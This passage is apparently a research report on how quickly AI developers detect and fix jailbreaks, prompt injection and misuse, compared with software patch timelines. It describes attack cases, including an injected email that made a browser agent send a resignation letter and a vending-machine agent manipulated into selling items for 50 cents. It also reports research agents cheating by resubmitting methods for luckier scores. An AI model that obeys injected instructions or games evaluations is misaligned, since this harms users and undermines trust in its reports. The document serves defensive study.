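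Older research found a similar rate. Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, examined more than 4,000 fixes in 682 open-source projects. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, cite that study for the estimate that 12% of security fixes were incomplete, which they define to include patches that introduce new flaws. Their own research, finished in 2022 and so also somewhat dated, covered 26 incomplete fixes in the Linux kernel. Most were discovered after 50 to 200 days, but one went unnoticed for 1,564 days because of a spelling error. They found these cases by searching public records for words such as "incomplete", so they couldn't include any that were still undiscovered.

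Some of the kernel developers mistook a symptom for the cause. Others introduced a new error while repairing the original one, or fixed the flaw in one place and overlooked similar code elsewhere. In one case, they corrected several file systems but missed another. An AI developer makes a comparable mistake by training a model to refuse a single wording of a request, though nobody can list all the other wordings the way a kernel developer can list the remaining file systems.

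AI can now write patches quickly, which makes checking them more important. Researchers at the password manager company 1Password used ChatGPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 to generate 6,080 patches for six recent vulnerabilities. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* reports that only 26.0% fixed the flaw without materially changing the program or making it less secure. According to noze's *Model-generated patches*, another 20.1% fixed the flaw but changed the program's behaviour, and 53.9% failed or introduced a new vulnerability. More than a third of the successful patches blocked the known exploit without correcting its cause.

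The researchers chose flaws that needed complex fixes and gave the models some inaccurate instructions, so these success rates aren't typical for AI. Newer models may also do better. The patches that blocked only the known exploit are still a useful warning, because a team that retested only that exploit would have marked them as finished.

### Two protective updates that caused outages

A hurried fix can do more damage than the attack it was meant to stop. In 2024, CrowdStrike had two ways of updating Falcon, its program that watches customers' computers for signs of attack. New versions went to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. New detection rules, which CrowdStrike regarded as configuration data rather than code, skipped these stages so that the company could keep up with attackers.

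At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a set of rules that made its Falcon software look for a 21st input value when it had only 20. The program read past the end of its data, and Windows crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), earlier tests missed the problem because every test rule accepted any value in the 21st field, so Falcon never needed to read it. The update disabled millions of Windows devices, according to The Hacker News (2024).

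CrowdStrike rolled back the update in 78 minutes, according to the timeline in its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), but this only helped computers that had not yet received it. About 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were back online on 29 July, ten days after the crash. CrowdStrike added the missing safety check to Falcon's code on 25 July, six days after the crash, and planned to have it available to all customers by 9 August, after three weeks. The response time therefore depends on which of these steps is treated as the end.

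Cloudflare's outage on 5 December 2025 began with its work on the React flaw. The company was gradually increasing the firewall's memory when engineers noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. They turned the tool off through a system that sends changes to every server within seconds. Turning it off triggered a bug that had been in Cloudflare's older software for years. Cloudflare (2025) reported that, for 25 minutes, websites accounting for about 28% of the web traffic it handled returned errors.

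Cloudflare had another outage less than three weeks earlier that is an even closer parallel to an AI classifier update. The company uses machine learning to tell bots from people, and it updates that classifier constantly to keep up with evasion. On 18 November, an automatic update to the classifier disrupted the network for about two hours and ten minutes, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025).

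Staged rollout would probably have made both companies' outages much smaller. The faults appeared almost immediately, so the first group of machines would have revealed them. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of its customers' computers and waited an hour, it could have spared nearly all the others. Cloudflare's automated alerts led engineers to declare an incident three minutes after the December change, but by then the change had reached every server. A check between stages could have stopped it at the first group, provided that group included the older software with the bug.

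Both companies have since moved towards releasing these quick updates in stages, which delays protection for some customers. If a company releases a filter in equal steps over six hours, the average customer gets it three hours later than with an instant release. That delay matters during a mass attack, but it's short compared with the weeks many organisations take to install the patch itself.

Cloudflare also decided that if its bot classifier breaks, traffic should pass through without a proper score instead of being dropped. That is sensible for most websites, but it would be a much worse default for a classifier that screens requests for help with biological weapons. Falling back to a less capable model might be safer in that case. So a developer has to decide in advance what should happen when a safeguard breaks, as well as how to roll it back.

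### From a patch or a rumour to a working exploit

The case for patching quickly has grown stronger in 2026 because AI has made it easier to build an attack from a small amount of information. A patch shows where the old code was wrong, and anyone who understands the change can look for machines without it. Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, used a language model to build a working exploit from published React patches in 30 minutes. Experienced specialists used to need days to do this, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*.

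Keeping a flaw secret until the patch is ready has also become harder. When Anand reported a serious flaw in an online shop, the vendor replied that ten other people had reported it in the previous six weeks. Another researcher agreed on a five-day embargo with Linux distributors to let them prepare their patches together. Within hours, third parties had independently found and published the same class of flaw, before any distributor had a patch ready. Microsoft confirmed that attackers were using it within 24 hours.

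Even a rumour of a flaw may be enough to find an exploit. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an open-source maintainer whose AI agents found an exploit from a rough idea of the flaw, before the public patch came out. These are individual cases, and people tend to report the striking ones, so they don't establish an average. But they do show that a vendor can't count on having a week between announcing a flaw and seeing attacks on it.

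The number of patches is growing as well. Microsoft's monthly release in July 2026 covered a record 622 vulnerabilities, according to IST's *Two Sandbox Escapes, One Coalition, and 622 Patches* (2026). Each patch adds work for the organisations that install it, and attackers can study it for clues about the flaw it fixes.

The developer of a hosted model is better placed here because it can change the weights or the classifier without publishing either, and can finish the rollout before it tells anyone what it fixed. Attackers can still probe the new version to see which requests it now refuses, and a description of a jailbreak can give a hint to anyone searching for variants. Secrecy also doesn't protect copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

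### Where the analogy breaks down

Hosting also removes most of the long delays in the patching records. Hosted agents have no equivalent of the 35% of software instances that were still unpatched after 28 days, except for customers who stay on an older version. Project Zero's vendor fix times are therefore a better comparison for hosted agents than Verizon's 43 days. But those fix times include work on phones and operating systems that a hosted service avoids, and the dated reports on AI agent products are more direct evidence.

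The analogy with software patching makes AI failures look easier to repair than they are. Each flaw that Afonso and colleagues tested was a path by which an attacker's input reached a dangerous operation, and a programmer could close that path. CrowdStrike's safety check likewise stops Falcon from reading a value that isn't there. When a model complies with a disguised harmful request, developers often have no equivalent place to put a check, because the same weights that produce the harmful answer also produce millions of useful ones.

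Testing is less conclusive too, because a model may refuse a request 99 times and comply on the hundredth. If a retrained model refuses the original attack in 100 independent runs, the 3/n rule puts the upper limit on the attack's success rate at about 3%. At that rate, someone who tried 100 times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

About one in ten of the Node.js patches failed against an exploit that their developers could in principle have tested, so a software patch is not certain to work. An AI developer, meanwhile, can rule out some failures entirely by removing a permission, such as an agent's ability to send email. Removing a permission is a policy change, so the fastest kind of fix can also be the most durable. A virtual patch, by contrast, is usually fast because it leaves the lasting repair for later.

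Removing a permission works only when the harm depends on an action the agent can do without. If users need the agent to send email, the developer has to judge which messages are safe to let through. If the answer itself is harmful, such as instructions for making a weapon, the only permission left to remove may be the user's access to the agent. Otherwise the developer has to rely on training and classifiers, and software patching records offer little evidence about how long either kind of fix will last.

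## Experiments on adapting defences to newly seen attacks

Controlled experiments offer more direct evidence about training and classifiers. Researchers update a defence using a few examples of an attack, then test it on new examples. This shows clearly how often the attack succeeds before and after the update, and often how much the update harms ordinary users. But few researchers time the update in hours or days. Most count the examples a defence needs, or vary the interval between updates.

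### Updating a defence from one example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed a new approach in which developers watch for new jailbreaks and quickly block each kind, instead of trying to build a model that nobody can jailbreak. They did so because attackers had publicly broken even strong defences within hours of release. Their benchmark, RapidResponseBench, measures how well a defence works after its developer has seen only a few successful attacks.

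The experiments assume that several attackers each find a strategy and keep modifying it as the defences change, and that the developer can recognise a harmful reply only after the user has received it, perhaps because checking is too slow to do while the reply is being written. The first attacks therefore succeed, and the defence can only stop later ones.

Peng and colleagues used six jailbreak strategies, ranging from disguising a request to approaching a forbidden subject gradually. For each strategy they prepared examples for the defences to learn from, new examples to test them on, and variants an attacker might try next. The harmful requests were different in each set, so a defence couldn't do well by memorising them. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each observed jailbreak, applying the same strategy to other harmful requests. Many of the imitations failed to capture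 the original strategy, but they still gave the defences far more to learn from.

The five defences they compared are all runtime-level fixes.

| Defence | What the developer changes | Kind of fix |
|---|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | Retrains the classifier that screens prompts | Classifier update |
| Embedding | Trains a simple classifier on numerical summaries of prompts | Classifier update |
| Regex | Blocks text patterns written by a language model | Policy change |
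| Guard few-shot | Shows the screening classifier the five most similar known attacks | Policy change |
| Defence prompt | Adds a reminder to the user's prompt | Policy change |

Guard fine-tuning worked best. After one example of each strategy, it cut the success of new attacks using the same strategies more than 240-fold (99.6%) and the success of the unseen variants more than 15-fold (93.6%). These are averages across GPT-4o and two small open models. Text patterns also cut the success of familiar attacks more than 15-fold after one example, but they were much less effective against variants.

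The imitations accounted for much of the benefit. The share of attacks that got past the fine-tuned classifier, averaged over familiar attacks and variants, fell from 12% with no imitations to about 1.3% with 1,000 per strategy. A developer can therefore make up for a shortage of real examples with computing power, which is useful when waiting for more examples means waiting for more successful attacks.

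Peng and colleagues measured the effect on ordinary users with harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. All five defences raised the refusal rate, and guard fine-tuning raised it least. After retraining the guard classifier, they reset its threshold to match the old refusal rate on the training data, so it did not catch more attacks simply by blocking more requests overall. The training data also included WildChat requests, which the original classifier had probably not been trained on. This may have made the retrained classifier appear to refuse fewer harmless requests than it would on a different service.

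Peng and colleagues say that developers would have to detect jailbreaks and release updates quickly for the approach to work, but they measured neither delay. Their experiment starts with a confirmed jailbreak and ends once the defence is updated, without deploying it. They also wrote the variants in advance, so no attacker studied the new classifier to find a way around it. Even a very fast update would do little about misuse in which a single reply can cause serious harm. The approach is better suited to stopping attackers who need many exchanges, because the developer has time to interrupt them.

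### Keeping a detector up to date

RapidResponseBench updates a defence once, while *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens over ten months. Its dataset has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, dated from February to December 2023. The harmless requests are real, but about 3,000 of the jailbreaks are reconstructions. Piet and colleagues drew ten a day from archived pages of a website where people shared and voted on jailbreaks, assuming that people mostly used popular or rising ones. The site supplied only 76 distinct jailbreaks, so the data are much less varied than the total suggests.

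A detector trained on the first month's data and never retrained gradually got worse, missing 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Over the whole period, it caught 95.8% of jailbreaks when Piet and colleagues set its threshold to flag 0.1% of harmless requests. Retraining it every week raised this to 99.7%.

The weekly updates needed no new human labels. Each week, the current detector labelled the new prompts, and its replacement was trained on those labels as if they were correct. This worked as well as having people label every prompt, but only when the first detector was trained on a month of human-labelled data. Piet and colleagues also tried starting with one week of data and retraining at different intervals. The table shows the share of jailbreaks each detector missed while flagging 0.3% of harmless requests.

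| Retraining interval | Missed with human labels | Missed with the detector's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.2% | 2.7% |
| One month | 0.2% | 4.4% |
| Two months | 0.4% | 4.5% |
| Never | 4.5% | 4.5% |

Retraining every two months was nearly as good as retraining every week when humans supplied the labels, but no better than never retraining when the detector supplied its own. Accurate labels therefore mattered more than frequent updates, probably because popular jailbreaks changed slowly in 2023. Averaging over ten months also hides what happens in the first few days of a new attack.

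Self-labelling fails when an attack looks nothing like earlier ones. Piet and colleagues tested two kinds of computer-generated jailbreak that were absent from the data. Of the jailbreaks that produced harmful replies, the detector caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. Retraining more often wouldn't have helped much, because the detector would have labelled most of these attacks harmless and the retrained version would have learned to do the same.

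They therefore built a second system that checks a prompt's effect rather than its wording. When the main model gives a harmful reply, the system separates the suspected jailbreak from the request and tries it with ten other harmful requests. If the replies cover at least five types of harm, it reports a jailbreak. It caught 51% and 79% of the successful computer-generated attacks. Since it needs a harmful reply first, it can't prevent the first success, but it can alert the developer that a fix is needed.

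Weekly retraining means an average wait of 3.5 days for the next training run, and the experiment doesn't include time for testing or release. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't try to evade the detector, so the slow decline they found is probably a best case for the developer.

### A classifier updated in under a day

The clearest timings come from a commercial guardrail, a classifier that screens requests to other companies' models and the models' replies. Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, sells it. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor began updating the guardrail with a largely automatic system in April 2026. Some of the researchers work for Sangfor, so they are reporting on their own company's product.

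When an attack gets through, Sangfor's security staff spend about two hours confirming it and writing a description. They also supply at least 30 examples. Language models take about five hours to write some 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples, and another three to check and rebalance them. Training takes about six hours on eight high-end graphics processors. The whole update takes about 16 hours, or 24 if the first round of training isn't good enough and the system adds a corrective round. Doing the same work by hand took 40 to 90 hours.

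Ming and colleagues report six updates in detail. Before one of them, the guardrail caught 42.6% of requests for help with gambling and wrongly flagged 17.8% of harmless requests on the subject. Afterwards it caught 98.9% and wrongly flagged 1.5%. Another update mainly corrected false positives. The guardrail had already caught nearly all harmful role-play requests, but it also flagged 66.9% of harmless ones. The update reduced that share to 1.7%, and the guardrail caught no fewer attacks.

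The system approves an update only if the retrained guardrail has an F1 score of at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one. Both missed attacks and false positives lower F1. Each round retrains the guardrail from the same base model on all the data kept so far, to preserve its performance on earlier threats. After six rounds, it scored higher than the original on five of six general safety tests and 0.2 points lower on the sixth. The five-point allowance resets each round, so small losses could add up, though they didn't here.

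These hours exclude the time needed to find 30 examples and the final release review, both of which may matter more than the update itself. The system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats in two months. Even at 24 hours each, 14 updates would take only 14 days of processing. Ming and colleagues say that the pace now depends on how quickly threats appear and pass release review, so faster training would probably make little difference. The system failed twice on the fifteenth threat, an attack in a language with little training data, which then went back to the security staff.

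Failing to detect an attack can delay a fix indefinitely. Ming and colleagues also tested *AdaptiveGuard*, which updates itself when a prompt looks unusual. It adapted to new jailbreak techniques, but misinformation about territorial claims never triggered an update because it looked like ordinary text. Sangfor still has people confirm each threat, partly to make it harder for attackers to poison the training data.

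### Rules written while the agent runs

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns agents' failures into written rules to avoid training altogether. After each task, a judge model reads everything the agent did. If it finds harm, the system writes a rule about what to check and how to respond. Before later tasks, the system adds the most relevant rules to the agent's system prompt, so the policy changes automatically.

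With DeepSeek V4 Flash as the agent, the success rate of prompt injections on AgentDojo, a standard test, fell from 49.0% to 0.42%. The agent completed as many ordinary tasks in that test as before. Its score on the harmless tasks in another test fell slightly, from 67.3% to 63.1%.

Le and colleagues also let attackers revise their prompts in response to the defended agent. One automated attacker succeeded 50% of the time against the undefended agent, 39.9% against a fixed classifier and 7.8% against the system that wrote rules. A stronger attacker's success rates were 98%, 97.9% and 17.8%, so the fixed classifier gave almost no protection against it. The rules helped less when the agent was Kimi K3, which was harder to attack in the first place. They reduced the first attacker's success from 28.1% to 10.5%. The attackers had a limited number of attempts at each harmful request and might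 do better with more.

Rules can quickly protect against further attacks if they describe an attack's method instead of its subject. Hu and Hooi (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, wrote their rules this way and tested them on attacks that arrived in batches of 20. After the first batch, attack success fell close to zero for all four kinds of jailbreak tested. Accuracy on general knowledge and mathematics questions mostly stayed within about two points of the undefended model's.

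In Hu and Hooi's own test, refusals of harmless requests rose from 3.6% to 9.6% as rules accumulated, although they write in their abstract that such refusals do not increase. The system sometimes misclassified harmless phrases as attacks, such as a request to "kill a process" on a computer. In both systems, a new rule applies from the next task onwards, without a separate test on harmless requests. Skipping this test makes the change fast, but users may be the first to discover a bad rule.

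Both systems also depend on recognising the failure. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compares each prompt with a store of known attacks and then checks the model's reply. If the first check misses an attack and the second catches it, the system adds the prompt to the store. Starting with an empty store, it went from detecting 3.3% of attacks to detecting 80.0% after about 90 adversarial prompts. But it can't learn from an attack that gets past both checks, and those are the attacks that most need a fix. Chang and colleagues also tested it on older models with weak protection, including GPT-3.5 Turbo.

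### Searching for a better way to retrain

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for model-level fixes to reduce ten failures, including jailbreaks, prompt injection, deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). The agents worked on small open models with two to seven billion parameters.

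For each failure, five agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and shared their results. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. The agents cost about $4 an hour each, so a full search cost at most about $960, plus the cost of computing for training and testing.

Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

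Share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents had to maximise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each. That mean is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, which stopped the agents from fixing one version of a failure and ignoring the others. When Chen and colleagues had agents work on a single benchmark instead, the improvement did not generalise.

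The best methods generalised when the agents had several benchmarks to improve. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced bad behaviour in almost all simulated conversations with an AI auditor. But some fixes were partial. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while two sycophancy runs with the full set-up closed only 23% and 29%.

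The agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best idea from a group of 28 safety researchers. The comparison favours the agents because the researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop an idea, couldn't test and revise it. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which probably scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues excluded the 2.4% of attempts in which they found the agents cheating, most often by resubmitting the same method to try for a luckier score.

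Chen and colleagues checked for lost ability with tests of general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. They rejected a method only if the new model's 95% confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the old model's. This rule catches serious damage but can miss smaller losses. For example, on a 500-question test that the old model passes 70% of the time, each interval extends about four points either way, so a drop of seven points could go unnoticed. They didn't test other abilities, such as writing code, or whether the fixes would survive extensive further training.

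They also tried the approach on a frontier model, giving Claude Sonnet 5 about 60 hours to improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best contained only about 2,400 examples and raised the model's score in the simulated conversations to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. A narrow correction to a large model may therefore need little data. But the model was still in development, and Anthropic would have had to test it much more broadly before release.

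A bigger limitation is that the agents began with working benchmarks, which don't yet exist for a newly discovered failure. If the failure appears only after days of work, each attempted fix may also need a long test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that some alignment research is hard to check, and that automating it could introduce serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. When fixes are similarly hard to check, a quick search might produce a convincing one that doesn't work.

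### Turning examples into days

Only two of these teams, Ming's and Chen's, measured how many hours it took to produce a fix, and they started and stopped timing at different points.

| Experiment | Kind of fix | Measure of speed | Time left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Classifier updates and policy changes | One example of each strategy | Detection, training, release |
| Piet and colleagues | Classifier update | Retraining every week, month or two months | Training, testing, release |
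| Ming and colleagues | Classifier update | 16 to 24 hours | Collecting examples, release review |
| Le and colleagues | Policy change | One failed task for each new rule | Time until the first recognised failure |
| Hu and Hooi | Policy change | One batch of 20 attacks | Time for 20 attacks to arrive |
| Chang and colleagues | Policy change | About 90 attacks | Time for 90 attacks to arrive |
| Chen and colleagues | Model-level fix | Up to 48 hours of searching | Building benchmarks, broad evaluation, release |

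The time needed to collect examples depends on how common the attack is and how often the developer recognises it:

Days = examples needed / (attacks per day × share recognised)

Needing fewer examples saves the most time when attacks are rare. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a day and the developer recognises one in ten. Collecting the 30 examples that Sangfor's system needs would take three days, several times longer than the update itself, while a method that works from one example would need a tenth of a day. At one attempt a day, Sangfor's system would need 300 days and the one-example method ten. Sangfor avoids some of this wait by also collecting examples from its own security tests, published research and online forums.

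Sangfor's 16 to 24 hours for updating a classifier and Chen's 48 hours for retraining the main model are a poor guide to how much longer retraining takes. Sangfor's process produced updates for a product in use, while Chen's mostly produced small research models that nobody planned to release. The 48 hours also included a search through many methods. A developer who already knew which method to use could retrain a small model in about half an hour.

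A fair comparison would apply all three kinds of fix to the same new failure and time each one from the first report to full rollout. Peng and colleagues came closest. They tested classifier updates and policy changes against the same attacks, but they didn't retrain the main models or record how long any fix took.

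## Laboratory disclosures about jailbreaks and misuse

Experiments leave out much of the work of noticing a failure and getting a fix to users. AI developers' disclosures describe fixes to products already in use, which went through every step, but the developers seldom date each step. The fullest record concerns Anthropic's Fable 5, which went offline three days after its release in June 2026. Journalists and US officials described the events, as did Anthropic.

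### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was open to the public, with classifiers meant to stop it from helping attackers. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards.

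Researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards within two days. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, but doesn't give the day. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials suggested telling the treasury secretary, and Jassy did so the same day. The UK's AI Security Institute had also announced on 9 June that it had made progress towards a universal jailbreak (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but the US government acted after learning of Amazon's findings.

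Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

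The shutdown was a policy change and took less than five hours from the order. Herrera and Nolan report that the government had also offered Anthropic the option of fixing the jailbreak, but 90 minutes was too short for that. Even at the fastest speeds in Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report, creating and evaluating a new classifier would have taken the whole 90 minutes, leaving no time to deploy it.

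Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks were deadlocked by Tuesday. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July.

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that targets the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases and sends the blocked requests to the less capable Opus 4.8, though it also flags more harmless coding requests. The 99% figure doesn't cover close variants of the technique, so it doesn't by itself establish a verified fix. If 1% of attempts got through, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 independent tries. Anthropic adds that the replies that get through may lack the detail an attacker would need.

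Government testers at CAISI tried both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That is reassuring about Fable 5 in general, but it gives little idea of how much the new classifier improved on the old one.

### The dispute over how serious the jailbreak was

The jailbreak got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tried the same tasks on weaker models and found that its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

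Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives a much more alarming account, in which Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and sided with Anthropic. Moussouris told Axios that the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking questions any defender would ask. Anthropic, rather than the government, had shared the report with Moussouris.

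Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself, because the vulnerabilities were relatively simple and can't show what the jailbreak would help attackers do with difficult ones.

The disagreement affects which fix was appropriate. Successful attacks that add nothing to an attacker's existing tools should count for almost nothing in any measure of exposure. If Anthropic was right, it could have left Fable 5 online for a week or two while it trained a classifier, with little added risk, but if the administration was right, even a few days might have been dangerous. Anthropic regarded the reported behaviour as a borderline case that its classifiers blocked only as a safety margin, so without the order it might have treated a fix as a low priority.

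### Why 19 days is not the training time

The 19 days between the order and Fable 5's return are a poor measure of how long the new classifier took to train, because Anthropic doesn't say when training started or finished. The company had reviewed what it believed to be Amazon's report by 12 June and announced the classifier on 30 June, so the work could have taken anywhere from a day or two to nearly three weeks. In 2025, Anthropic said ordinary classifier adjustments took up to ten days. If this one took ten, other matters account for the remaining nine.

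The dispute probably took up some of that time. On the day of the order, Anthropic called it a misunderstanding and objected to recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak, so it may not have started on a fix right away. It then spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government, Amazon and other partners. CAISI also had to test the result. A finished classifier would not have helped the public until the government lifted its order, and Anthropic couldn't set that date.

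The early return of Mythos 5 is further evidence that engineering didn't determine the whole timetable. The government approved it for some organisations four days before lifting the controls on Fable 5, even though Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. That approval depended on who would use the model. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, counts 19 days to the lifting of the controls on 30 June, but that was the 18th day after the order, and Fable 5 became available again on the 19th.

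A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order by moving to fix the jailbreak or pausing access. The source was defending the government's decision, however, and nobody can test the claim. An earlier pause might have been shorter, because Anthropic could have ended it once it was satisfied with a fix.

Anthropic has continued to change Fable 5's classifiers since the model's return. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an update on 7 August cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. The update corrected excessive caution rather than a jailbreak, so it doesn't give a second measurement of how quickly Anthropic can block one.

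### Retraining the agent in ChatGPT Atlas

OpenAI used retraining to deal with a different kind of failure, prompt injection, in its Atlas browser, which includes an agent that reads web pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reports that after Atlas launched in October 2025, outside researchers showed how a few hidden words in a document could manipulate the agent. On 22 December, OpenAI announced an update with a newly trained model and stronger safeguards around it (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025).

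The update was a response to a new class of prompt injections that OpenAI had discovered by using reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the browser agent. The attacking model proposes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns the agent's likely actions and private reasoning. The attacking model then revises the injection and tries again. In one attack it found, a malicious email made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply.

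OpenAI trains updated versions of the agent against such attacks, prioritizing those that still succeed. It also uses records of successful attacks to improve monitoring, the safety instructions in the agent's context and other safeguards. The Atlas fix therefore combined retraining with runtime changes. OpenAI doesn't report how often the new attacks succeeded before or after the update, and it made both kinds of change together, so readers can't tell how much the retraining contributed.

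OpenAI says in the announcement that every Atlas user had the new model by 22 December, but not when it discovered the attacks, began or finished training, or started the rollout. Atlas launched in October, so the rollout must have happened less than three months after launch. But OpenAI was working on defences before the launch, so it may have found the attacks before then.

The missing dates matter less here than they would for an attack already in use. If nobody outside OpenAI knew about these injections, exposure was close to zero however long the training took. This is a major advantage of finding failures internally, and it lets a developer choose a slow fix that it expects to last. But OpenAI can't be certain that it found the injections first, because an outsider could have discovered the same attack without reporting it.

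Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, told Nolan that red-teaming catches obvious failures but doesn't change the underlying problem. Eriksen thinks the agent needs much clearer limits on what it may do and whose instructions it should follow. OpenAI thinks nobody is likely to solve prompt injection completely. It advised users to keep the agent logged out of websites when a task doesn't require an account. Users can make this policy change immediately because it requires no retraining.

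### GPT-Red and the wait for the next model

OpenAI has since made this kind of attack part of its ordinary model training. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that trains alongside a varied group of defending models. GPT-Red earns a reward for causing a failure, such as a successful prompt injection. The defenders earn one for resisting the attack and completing their original task, so they can't succeed by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied attacks.

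OpenAI used as much computing power on GPT-Red as on some of its largest post-training runs, which follow a model's initial training on text. In a recreated red-teaming contest, GPT-Red found successful attacks against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. An attacker this effective can help a developer learn of failures sooner, which faster training cannot do.

The fixes still reach users through new models. Over about six months, OpenAI used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train each production model since GPT-5.3, and it used the finished version for GPT-5.6. On OpenAI's hardest test of what it calls direct prompt injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier. The four-month gap between the models doesn't show how long OpenAI took to fix any particular attack. Users of the older model had to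 rely on other safeguards until they could switch.

An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. Several model generations later, it succeeds less than 10% of the time against Sol. Across all of GPT-Red's direct injections, Sol fails on only 0.05%. OpenAI measured GPT-Red's success in settings it had kept out of training, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation. But it had trained Sol against GPT-Red, and a different attacker might succeed more often.

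Another of GPT-Red's discoveries had no finished fix when OpenAI published these results on 15 July 2026. GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the vulnerabilities, and new safeguards were being tested. Fifty cents was the lowest price the machine allowed. If software enforces that minimum, a higher minimum for expensive items might have prevented the two pricing failures without retraining.

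### Bans and later safeguards in misuse campaigns

Developers usually respond to organised misuse by banning accounts. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators detect suspicious activity, work out what the user was doing, identify who was responsible if they can, ban the accounts and then use what they learned to strengthen safeguards. Banning an account takes little time, so most of the delay before a ban probably comes from detection and investigation. Any improvement to a classifier comes after the ban.

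Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, fraud and surveillance. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), Anthropic released the report on 10 September and had banned the accounts and strengthened its safeguards in each case. But Anthropic generally doesn't say when it detected an operation, banned the accounts or changed a safeguard, so there are too few dates to calculate a typical response time.

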